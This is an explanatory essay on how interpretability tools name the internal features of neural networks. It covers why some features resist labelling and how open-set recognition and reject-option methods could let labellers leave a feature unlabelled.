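# Detecting model features that no human-supplied concept describes

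## How model features get their labels

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. Much of the work is naming the network's thousands or millions of internal units, which respond strongly to some inputs and weakly or not at all to others. Researchers want a word or short phrase for each unit, such as "dog snout", "Arabic text" or "error in computer code". People then rely on those names. Anthropic, for instance, experimented with features of this kind as practical tools when it assessed the behaviour of its language model Claude Opus 4.6. There are too many units to name by hand, so software does most of the naming, and most of that software names every unit it examines, even when no available name fits.

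### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network turns its input, such as an image or a sentence, into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer into an output. The numbers in between are its activations. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then computes a list of activations for each token at each layer. A neuron is one position in such a list, at a layer where the network's design gives individual positions a special role, usually by applying a simple non-linear function to each number separately. In image networks, "neuron" usually means a channel, which is a pattern detector that the network applies at every location in the image, so its activation is a small map of numbers rather than a single number.

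Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes neurons in image models that detect curves or dog heads, but reports that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. According to the essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation that captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of the about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier language model, or under 2%.

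One proposed cause is superposition. A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature can be any direction in that space, whether or not it lines up with a neuron, and the activations are a sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a feature's direction and each x is how strongly that feature is present. A 1,000-dimensional space can hold only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are almost at right angles. In superposition, a layer uses those extra directions to represent more features than it has dimensions.

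Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in very small networks, which they trained to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover the features. When the features were active on every input, the network stored the two most important and lost the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored more than two in overlapping directions, which caused some interference between them. A neuron in such a network contributes to several directions at once, which would explain its mixed responses. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this generalises from toy networks to real ones.

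The word "feature" therefore covers any neuron, direction or sparse autoencoder latent (explained below) whose activation researchers treat as one unit of meaning. Definitions differ on whether that meaning must have a name. The web page for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, a set of interpretability tools, describes a feature as a detector that lights up when the AI recognises a specific concept, so its definition requires a concept. *Position*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), more carefully defines a feature as one of the numerical values that represent an input, a concept as a quality that people can describe in ordinary language, and an interpretable feature as one whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept. Under that definition, a feature can exist and contribute to the model's computation without being interpretable.

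### Sparse autoencoders

If the useful directions do not line up with neurons, something has to find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized model. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, converts an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f₁, f₂, …, none of them negative. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from that list:

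x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a learned direction and b is a learned constant. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows with the size of the f values. For any one token, the penalty drives all but a few of these values to zero. Each entry in the long list is called a latent, and the full set of directions is called the SAE's dictionary.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent in the largest dictionary responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers set this latent to ten times its maximum value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. They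 also found random latents significantly easier to explain than random neurons.

The dictionaries were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. About 65% of the latents in that dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

SAE training doesn't involve words, so each latent starts with only a number. The Golden Gate Bridge latent is number 31,164,353, and a person or a program has to look at what activates it and name it. Even a small model can have hundreds of thousands of latents to label. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used one SAE for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Together these SAEs had 425,984 latents, compared with 239,616 neurons in the model. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues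 (2025) released SAEs for every layer of the newer Gemma 3 models, up to the version with 27 billion parameters.

### From activations to a label

Automatic labelling methods differ a good deal in their machinery, but most of them follow the same four steps:

1. Run the network on a probe set, a collection of images or texts, and record how strongly the feature responds to each item.
2. For every candidate label, compute a match score: a number for how well the label fits the recorded activations.
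3. Take the candidate with the highest score.
4. Report that candidate as the feature's label.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) describes almost exactly this procedure for image networks. For each neuron, the method averages the activation map for each probe image into one number, then compares the resulting list with a corresponding list for each candidate word. Following the best-match rule, it labels the neuron with the word whose list is most similar, the "arg max" of the similarity.

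The rule always returns a label. Suppose the match score runs from 0 (no fit) to 1 (perfect fit) and the only candidates are "ladder", "violin" and "harbour". Two hypothetical features might score as follows.

| | ladder | violin | harbour | Reported label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | ladder |
| Feature B | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.03 | ladder |

Both features are labeled "ladder", which describes feature B well but is only the least bad of three poor candidates for feature A. The rule compares the candidates only with one another, not with an outside standard, so it always selects a label if the list has at least one candidate. Dividing every score in the table by ten would leave both labels unchanged.

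The last step drops the score of 0.05, which was a warning that the label may fit poorly. Without the score, a reader who sees the word "ladder" can't ask whether 0.05 is low for this kind of score (on some scales it may not be). Labels often circulate without scores. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists latents beside descriptions that GPT-4o-mini wrote for Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. One description reads "Mathematical expressions related to derivatives". Another refers to terms for specialised or technical concepts in various fields of study, which is broad enough to fit a wide range of texts. The table shows where each latent is active but not how well its description fits.

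In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), 79% of randomly chosen SAE latents got a rule describing when they fire, but only 26% passed a test on held-out data. The share that passes will vary with the method and the strictness of the test, but a gap this large means that the existence of a label is weak evidence that it is correct.

### Three kinds of vocabulary

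What the best-match rule can return depends on its vocabulary, the set of concepts or words from which it chooses.

Early automated methods chose labels from a fixed list of concepts with annotated examples. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes Network Dissection, a method of this kind for image models. It uses 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, and images annotated to show where each concept appears, in most cases down to the pixel. The method scores a feature against a concept by comparing the regions where the feature is active with the regions where the concept is present. But each new concept needs new annotations, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a unit will score badly if it matches an understandable concept that is missing from the list.

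CLIP-Dissect avoids the annotation by using a large word list. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts, to estimate how well any word suits any picture. Oikarinen and Weng used 20,000 common English words by default, but a user can easily swap in another list. The accuracy of the labels depends heavily on the list. They tested the method on the output neurons of an image classifier, where the correct label is the class name. When the list consisted of the class names, the similarity in meaning between the chosen and correct labels was 0.97, where 1 means identical. It fell to 0.53 with the 20,000 common words and 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words. The neurons and probe images were the same in all three tests, and the best-match rule gave every neuron a label in each.

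Both kinds of list are closed vocabularies, because somebody fixes them before examining the features. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), however, classes CLIP-Dissect as "open-vocabulary". Users of CLIP-Dissect can supply any words they like, but once a run has begun, it cannot return a concept outside the list.

A language model can also write a label in free text instead of choosing one from a list. In the basic approach that Peng and colleagues describe, researchers show a language model some texts that activate the feature strongly and some that do not, and ask it for the concept that the activating texts share. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses ten documents of each sort and instructs the model to summarise "the common attribute or property that causes the feature to activate". Free text avoids errors caused by a word missing from the list, but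 the best-match rule still applies, because the instruction assumes that a common property exists. The rule is more explicit in a prompt that *AnyBottle* (2026) reproduces from an earlier system, in which a language model runs experiments on a neuron before naming it. If 25 rounds pass without a final answer, the model is told to give a label based on the hypothesis in which it is most confident, even though it may have little confidence in that hypothesis.

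A newer technique uses free text to describe whole activations instead of single features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They object that an SAE can express an activation only as a weighted sum of items from a fixed dictionary, which has gaps. A concept can therefore be missed because no latent represents it, as with the London boroughs, or because no available word describes the latent that does. Their own method is not limited to a fixed list, but it still produces a description whether or not it is true. In an example from Anthropic's lay summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an explanation cited a phrase about wearing a white jacket,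 though the input contained nothing like it.

A few pipelines allow a feature to go unlabelled. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has GPT-4o-mini read the sentences that activate a feature most strongly, ten for example, and mark the feature "Unlabelable" if they lack a clear common theme. Adding this option to a labelling tool is trivial, but deciding when to use it is hard. Oikarinen and Weng themselves observed that not every neuron corresponds to a clear concept, but the best-match rule cannot identify those that don't. That requires a standard from outside the list of candidates, strict enough to reject "ladder" for feature A and lenient enough to keep it for feature B.

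## Five reasons a feature can lack a good label

If a labelling tool with such a standard rejected "ladder" for feature A, we would learn that no word on the list fits, but not why. The list might be too short, the tool might have made a mistake, or the feature might mean nothing, and each of these calls for a different response. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, suggests that a neuron could defy a short explanation because it represents many distinct concepts, or because it represents a single concept that humans don't understand or don't have words for. Including the simpler failures, there are five cases to tell apart.

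### The five cases

| Case | What is true of the feature | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | It responds to one ordinary concept, which the vocabulary lacks | The match score rises sharply when someone adds the concept to the list |
| Mixture or fragment | It responds to several unrelated concepts, or to an arbitrary part of one | Its activating inputs fall into groups with separate names, or another feature fires exactly where this one unexpectedly fails to |
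| Noise or artefact | It follows no stable pattern, or it reflects the training of the decomposition and not the model | The apparent pattern does not recur on new inputs, or nothing in the model's activations accounts for the feature |
| Missed label | A fitting label was available, but the tool did not choose it | A person or another tool finds a label that passes the same check on new inputs |
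| Alien feature | It follows a stable pattern and the model uses it, but no available human concept adequately expresses it | Tests confirm the pattern and its effect on the model, and varied attempts to name it all fail |

The cases can overlap. One part of a mixture, for example, may be a concept that the list lacks.

The line between a missing concept and a missed label depends on the vocabulary. If a tool picks labels from a fixed list, a concept is missing when the list has no word for it. A label is missed when the right word is on the list but the tool doesn't choose it, either because it scores the word's fit to the probe images inaccurately or because the probe set contains too few examples of the concept. If the tool writes labels in free text, every ordinary concept is available in principle, so a failure to name one always counts as a missed label.

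Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, argue that fixed concept lists often fail on neurons in the middle layers of image networks, because a single word rarely captures what those neurons detect. Their system captions the images that activate a neuron most, and a language model condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions. The system then generates ten new images from each candidate and tests which candidate's images activate the neuron best. In a crowdsourced comparison, people chose its description as the best more than twice as often as the strongest rival method's. The two methods differed in how they labelled neurons as well as in vocabulary, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Oikarinen and Weng's test on output neurons is cleaner evidence that labels can fail because the list lacks the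 right concept, since they changed only the word list.

An alien feature is the hardest case to establish, because the only evidence that no concept fits is that attempts to find one have failed. Definitions also differ in strictness. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that are "effectively untranslatable" into human terms, which excludes those that people lack but could learn with effort or a good explanation. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) requires only that no adequate human counterpart be available. The definition in the table follows this looser standard, so a feature can stop being alien once people develop a concept for it. Whether any feature meets even this definition is an open question.

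### Why a low score cannot identify the cause

A problem with either the label or the feature lowers the match score, so Feature A's score of 0.05 could result from any of the five cases.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, showed how much a description's score can depend on the model that writes it. They had several language models describe latents from the same SAE, then measured what share of each latent's strongest activations involved the described concept. On a scale from 0 to 1, descriptions by Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, averaged 0.35, and descriptions by GPT-4o averaged 0.73. Anyone using only the small model would have found many latents that seemed unnameable, but a large share of them had a good label that the model missed.

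They call this measure purity and combine it with three others:

- Clarity: a language model writes new texts from the description. Do they activate the feature more than ordinary texts do?
- Responsiveness: among natural texts, do those that express the concept activate the feature more strongly than those that don't?
- Faithfulness: when researchers amplify or reverse the feature, does the model's output contain more of the concept?

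Comparing the scores gives information that no single score provides. One latent responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Clarity was low because new texts about belts did not activate the latent. Responsiveness and purity were high because the natural texts that activated it did mention belts. Together, these scores suggest that a better label existed but was missed. For another latent, 7657, the description captured the main concept but purity was low, which Puri and colleagues read as a clear sign that the latent responds to a mixture of concepts.

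Low purity alone would not have been enough, however. It also appeared for latent 10647, where responsiveness was low too and they blamed an overly broad description. These measures also don't single out an alien feature, because all four start from a proposed description. If every proposal is wrong, all four can be low even when the feature is orderly.

### Mixtures and fragments

As *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) points out, SAEs that do best on reconstruction and on keeping few latents active routinely mix concepts.

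SAEs can also split a concept, so that one latent in a small SAE becomes several in a larger one. This is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A is for Absorption* using the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found one latent for tokens beginning with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens beginning with a capital "L". This kind of splitting does little harm because both latents have a clear name.

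Feature absorption is a worse problem. In another SAE, latent 6510 seemed to detect tokens that start with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms). Yet it did not fire on the token "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", carried the first-letter information instead. Switching off latent 1085 hurt the model's ability to name that letter far more than switching off any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from latent 1085, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

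The penalty on active latents causes this. Because "short" always starts with "s", an SAE can reconstruct both facts with one active latent instead of two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently. The researchers then changed the data so that feature 1 fired only alongside feature 0, and one latent detected "feature 0 without feature 1" while another reconstructed the two together. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

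Latent 6510 is a fragment because no ordinary concept has the boundary "starts with S, except for *short*", but its label would look right to anyone who saw only its strongest activations. An incomplete label for a mixture can pass a check just as easily. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random test set will probably contain neither, in which case the label "Socrates" gets a perfect score because "does not fire" is the right prediction for every test item.

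Their own test avoids this by asking a language model to use a feature's description to rank three texts, one each from the feature's low, medium and high activations. Across more than 600 SAEs, the model got the full order right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that account for the largest shares of activation, and 64.1% for the others. The gap is small and did not appear in two of the seven SAE designs, but there is no sign that the features contributing most are the easiest to describe.

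Zhang and Wang also found fragments that can be identified only by their effects. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small open language model, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired on 316 and 57 tokens, with only seven in common. But their decoder directions were similar, and adding either one to the model's activations raised the probability of the same next token in at least 15 of 18 test prompts. A labeller looking only at the inputs would report two concepts. Zhang and Wang call this pattern sharding.

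### Dense latents: apparent noise with a function

SAEs are trained to have latents that fire rarely, yet some fire on 10% to 50% of all tokens. These dense latents are hard to interpret from the text that activates them, and some researchers treated them as a by-product of training and tried to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested that view on Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions covered by one SAE's dense latents from the model's activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. If training created dense latents, new ones should have appeared, but almost none did. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again, so dense latents must reflect something in the model.

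Sun and colleagues then sorted dense latents into six kinds, each with its own test and cut-off.

| Kind | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 |
| Context-binding | The topic that is currently active in a text | When amplifying a latent changes the topic of the model's continuation, over 75% of changes go the predicted way |
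| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the choice of the next token | Over 0.2 of the encoder weight lies in those directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the latent most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts firing with a score (AUC) above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
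| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

The position and alphabet latents are examples of the missed-label case. "Distance from the start of the sentence" is an ordinary idea, but a labeller that looks for a shared meaning among the activating words won't find it. The alphabet latents concern the next token, so a labeller has to look there rather than at the activating text. Similarly, some nullspace latents activate on tokens with no clear theme, but removing these latents changes the confidence of the model's next-token predictions.

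The context-binding latents are harder to classify. In one text, a pair of them seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. A language model wrote specific explanations when given examples from a single text, such as references to a particular book series, but vague ones when given examples from several texts, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". Under the table of five cases, this looks like a mixture, since the activating inputs fall into groups with separate names. Sun and colleagues suggest instead that the latents all mark whichever topic is current. If so, a label was available all along, because people can describe that function. The amplification tests support this reading, since amplifying a latent brought up the topic it had marked in that text. But Sun and colleagues could not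 rule out that the latents encode something general and uninterpretable, which would make them candidates for the alien case.

The six kinds cover less than half of the dense latents, and the PCA latents have a mathematical description but no obvious meaning. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the unclassified latents are noisy sums of ordinary features. The retraining experiment can't settle this because it shows only that the directions as a group come from the model, which doesn't establish that each latent represents something.

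### Sorting a whole SAE by cause

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to diagnose all 16,384 latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Three language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each described every latent. Three metrics scored how well each description separated activating text from other text, one by token, one by whole passage and one by similarity of meaning. Three interpretability experts used a visual tool to compare this evidence with 20 activating examples per latent, and each assigned one of five final categories to about a hundred latents. A classifier extended their judgements to the rest.

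| DECODE category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Where it falls among the five cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 | None: the label fits |
| Incoherent Splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 | Fragment |
| Missed Syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 | Missed label (a pattern in the form of the words) |
| Missed Context | 731 | 243 | 590 | Missed label (a pattern in topic or tone) |
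| Noisy Activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 | Noise, and whatever else shows no visible pattern |

One fragment was a latent that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. Both descriptions were accurate, and the expert saw the arbitrary boundary only when reading them side by side.

These totals are less reliable than they look, because each expert's count of over 7,000 noisy latents is based on 16 to 25 that the expert had labelled by hand. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 latents, which one of them had labelled with help from a language model. The experts' manual labels had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65, averaged over the categories, while the classifier's labels scored 0.23 to 0.29. Automatic cut-offs on the scores were still worse at identifying noise. They identified 10% of the noisy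 latents in the reference set and classified 58% as well explained, whereas the experts' sessions identified 67% to 87%.

Agreement among the three describing models also influenced the experts. The tool grouped similar phrases from different models, and one expert read these groups before looking at the examples. For latent 10361, the shared phrase was "missing". The expert found few matches in the examples and marked the description as inadequate, then reversed the decision after noticing paraphrases such as "citation omitted". The same expert reversed two more judgements in this way. The two experts who studied the examples first did not anchor on the shared phrases. The models can also agree on a phrase that fits poorly. For latent 582, an expert who could see no concept in the examples checked them against the shared phrase "careful examination of records" and found several mismatches.

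Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the SAE, not the describing models, and that the SAE should be retrained. But they have no category for an alien feature. An expert marks a latent as noisy when the examples show no discernible pattern and the describing models disagree, and a coherent feature that nobody can name would meet both conditions. They acknowledge that the scheme may be incomplete, and suggest that mixtures, and features defined by their effect on the output, may need their own categories. Sun and colleagues' alphabet latents are defined by their effect on the output, and an expert who saw only their activating text could easily have marked them as noisy. The 7,000 or so noisy latents may therefore include some coherent ones, and finding them would require a test of coherence that doesn't depend on anyone recognising the pattern.

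## Open-set recognition and the option to refuse

A labelling tool must be able to leave a feature unlabelled before anyone can ask why it has no label. Image classifiers have the same problem. One that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses will put a teapot into one of those three groups unless its designers give it another option. Classifier researchers have a theory of when a classifier should refuse to choose, and much of it also applies to labelling features.

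### The price of a wrong answer

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe a classifier that can refuse as a predictor, which picks a label, combined with a rejector, which decides whether to release it. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out the best possible rejector for a simple case. Suppose that a correct label costs nothing, a wrong label costs 1 and a refusal costs d, where d is less than 0.5. Let p be the probability that the most likely label is correct. Then:

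expected cost of answering = p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

cost of refusing = d

The classifier should refuse when p is less than 1 − d, because the expected loss from giving the label, 1 − p, is then greater than d, the loss from refusing. This is Chow's rule. If d is 0.2, the classifier should refuse whenever p is below 0.8. A label with a probability of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.3, which is more than the loss from refusing, while a label with a probability of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.1. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that the rule only requires knowing whether p is above the threshold, so in this example probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

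The value of d depends on what people will do with the labels. Setting d to 0.2 treats a false label as five times as bad as a blank. Someone browsing features for ideas might set d higher than someone relying on the labels to audit a model, and so refuse less often.

Selective classification replaces a penalty for refusal with a target accuracy, set by the user, for the labels the system releases. The system then tries to label as many inputs as it can while meeting that target. The share of inputs it labels is called the coverage. With either a penalty or a target, stricter standards leave more inputs unlabeled, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) recommends plotting the error rate against the refusal rate to show this trade-off.

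### Uncertain inputs and unknown inputs

Chow's rule works only as well as the estimate of p, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues warn that deep neural networks often estimate such probabilities badly. The teapot poses a more basic problem, because the classifier divides a total probability of 1 among cat, dog and horse and leaves nothing for "none of these". As a result, p can only measure how much better "cat" fits than "dog" or "horse".

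Hendrickx and colleagues therefore separate two grounds for refusal. Ambiguity rejection applies where the predictor can't distinguish between known classes, as with a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog. Novelty rejection applies where the input is too unlike anything in the training data. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of the field, warns that "uncertain is not unknown", and that unknown inputs need not look uncertain to the system. The teapot, for example, won't necessarily get about a third of the probability for each animal.

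A simple classifier can assign a high probability to a class even when the input is far from every training example. Suppose it separates two classes with a straight boundary and computes the probability of one class as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), where t is the distance from the boundary on that class's side. The probability is 0.5 at the boundary, 0.95 at a distance of 3 and 0.99995 at a distance of 10. It keeps rising with distance, even if no training example was that far out. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) describes the same behaviour in support vector machines, an older family of classifiers, where an unknown input far from the boundary gets a wrong label with very strong apparent evidence.

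### Open-space risk

In open-set recognition, a system encounters classes that were absent from its training, and it must either assign each input to a known class or mark it as unknown. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) gave this problem its first formal treatment in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They call the region far from all known examples "open space" and argue that a classifier has no good basis for assigning any label there.

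To measure how much a classifier does so anyway, let f(x) be 1 where it accepts an input x as a member of the class and 0 where it does not. Let S be a large ball that contains the training examples of the class and all the open space that the classifier accepts, and let O be that accepted open space. The open-space risk is

R(f) = ∫ₒ f(x) dx ÷ ∫ₛ f(x) dx

The fraction is the volume of accepted open space divided by the total volume that the classifier accepts. It is 0 when the classifier accepts only inputs near known examples, and approaches 1 when almost everything it accepts is open space. Rejecting every input would avoid the risk but be useless, so Scheirer and colleagues define open-set recognition as minimising the sum of the open-space risk and a weighted measure of errors on the training data.

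A labeller that always takes the best match does nothing to limit this risk. When the class is "gets some label", f(x) is 1 everywhere. If the known examples fill a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions and S has radius r, the risk is 1 − 1/rⁿ, which approaches 1 as S grows. In two dimensions, the risk is 0.75 at a radius of 2 and 0.99 at a radius of 10. In ten dimensions, it exceeds 0.999 at a radius of 2.

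A cut-off on probability may not help, because in the two-class example the region where p exceeds 0.8 also extends forever. Scheirer and colleagues' method added a second boundary parallel to the first, so that a class occupies a slab instead of everything on one side of a plane. This removes much of the open space, but the slab still extends forever in its other directions. Limiting the region in every direction requires a score that falls as an input moves away from the known examples.

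### Scores for spotting unknowns

The simplest score is the highest class probability. A neural network usually produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns these class scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Softmax depends only on the differences between the class scores, so 10, 5 and 5 give the same top probability, 0.987, as 2, −3 and −3. The second set, however, may mean that the network found little evidence for any class.

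OpenMax, by Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, uses the whole pattern of class scores. A photograph of a hammerhead shark normally raises the scores for other sharks and large fish too, so a high hammerhead score without that accompaniment is suspicious. The method has four steps:

1. For each class, average the class scores of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
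2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. This distribution comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest or smallest values in a sample.
3. For a new image, use the fitted distributions to estimate how likely it is to be an outlier for each of the leading classes.
4. Lower the scores of those classes accordingly, give the amount removed to an extra class called "unknown", and convert the results to probabilities.

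The system refuses to classify an input if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the highest probability falls below a cut-off. In one example, an artificial image designed to fool the network had a softmax probability of 1.0 for "baseball", which OpenMax reduced to 0.00. An image of a real baseball scored 0.94 under both softmax and OpenMax.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images, including 15,000 fooling images and 15,000 from 360 categories the network had never seen. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best cut-off, and 9,847 more than the network with no option to refuse. They also proved that OpenMax limits open-space risk when distance is measured between patterns of class scores. The proof doesn't cover unknown classes that produce nearly the same pattern as a known one. For example, an unfamiliar species of shark can produce a pattern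 close to the hammerhead average, so OpenMax also keeps the ordinary probability cut-off.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, kept the information about overall level that softmax discards. Their energy score is

E(x) = −T × log(e^(f₁/T) + e^(f₂/T) + …)

where the f values are the class scores and T is a constant called the temperature, which can be set to 1. High class scores give low energy, which counts as evidence that the input is familiar. The two sets of scores above, with identical top probabilities, have energies of about −10 and −2. Liu and colleagues give a real case from a network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles. A familiar image and a photograph of a house number got top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

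Distance scores use the network's internal representation of the input instead of its class scores. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) fits a bell-shaped distribution to each known class and measures the distance to the nearest one, adjusted for its spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) assumes no particular shape and uses the distance to the k-th nearest known example. Both scores grow as an input moves away from the known examples, so a cut-off on either limits the region accepted as known. Both have trouble detecting unknowns close to known classes, and *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) reports that the Mahalanobis score gets worse in such cases.

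No score removes the difficulty entirely. *CORE* (2026) notes that any method based on class scores will miss an unknown input that receives a confident score, and that the success of distance methods varies considerably with the network's architecture. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects more generally that these scores test whether an input leads to an unconfident prediction or an unusual internal representation, while the user wants to know whether it comes from outside the known classes. Where the answers to these questions differ, the method will make errors that no cut-off can remove.

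### Measuring success

Researchers compare scores using two main measures. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen known input is scored as more familiar than a randomly chosen unknown one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it doesn't depend on a cut-off. The false positive rate at 95% acceptance (FPR95) is the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts when the cut-off is set to accept 95% of known inputs.

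A score can have a good AUROC and a poor FPR95. Across six collections of unknown images, Liu and colleagues found that using the highest class probability gave an average AUROC of 0.909 but still accepted 51% of the unknowns. Using energy raised the AUROC only to 0.919 but reduced the share of unknowns accepted to 33%. On a collection of textures, one score had the better AUROC and the other had the better FPR95. When Liu and colleagues retrained the network with a large set of unrelated images as examples of the unknown, it accepted only 3% of unknowns on average. A labelling tool could use this method only if it had a supply of features known to match no concept.

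### From images to features

The correspondence with feature labelling is fairly direct.

| In image classification | In feature labelling |
|---|---|
| An image | A feature's activations across the probe set |
| A class, such as "dog" | A concept in the vocabulary |
| The score for each class | The match score for each concept |
| Training images with known classes | Features with verified labels |
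| An image from an unknown class | An unmatched feature |

Designers can add a rejector in any of the three positions that Hendrickx and colleagues describe. A cut-off on the match score is a rejector that depends on the predictor's output. A prompt that lets a language model answer "Unlabelable" builds the rejector into the predictor. A check that runs before labelling and discards features with no stable pattern is a separate filter.

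*Towards Open Vocabulary Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes open-vocabulary systems, which use a large vocabulary to name classes absent from their training, from open-set systems, which only have to mark those classes as unknown. By these definitions, CLIP-Dissect may be open-vocabulary, but it is not open-set.

The analogy is weakest in the row for known examples. Bendale and Boult had about a thousand training images per class and fitted each Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances. Very few features have verified labels. The output neurons of an image classifier have them, but there is normally only one neuron per class, and one example is not enough to estimate how much features for the same concept vary. Output neurons are also unusual because training forces each one to respond to a named class, so a cut-off that suits them may be wrong for features in the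 middle of the network.

Match scores are not probabilities either, and turning them into probabilities can produce almost any decision. Recall features A and B, whose best match was "ladder" with scores of 0.05 and 0.90. The scores for "violin" and "harbour" were 0.04 and 0.03 in both cases. Applying softmax to the three scores, after dividing them by a temperature, gives these probabilities for "ladder":

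| Temperature | Feature A | Feature B | Decision under Chow's rule with d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.54 | Refuse both |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | Above 0.99 | Refuse A, label B |
| 0.001 | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 | Label both |

Only the middle row gives the result we want, and we can identify it only because we already know which label is good. Choosing a temperature for real features would again require a set with verified labels. Tools for labelling neurons therefore tend to apply a cut-off to the match score itself, though some use a significance test.

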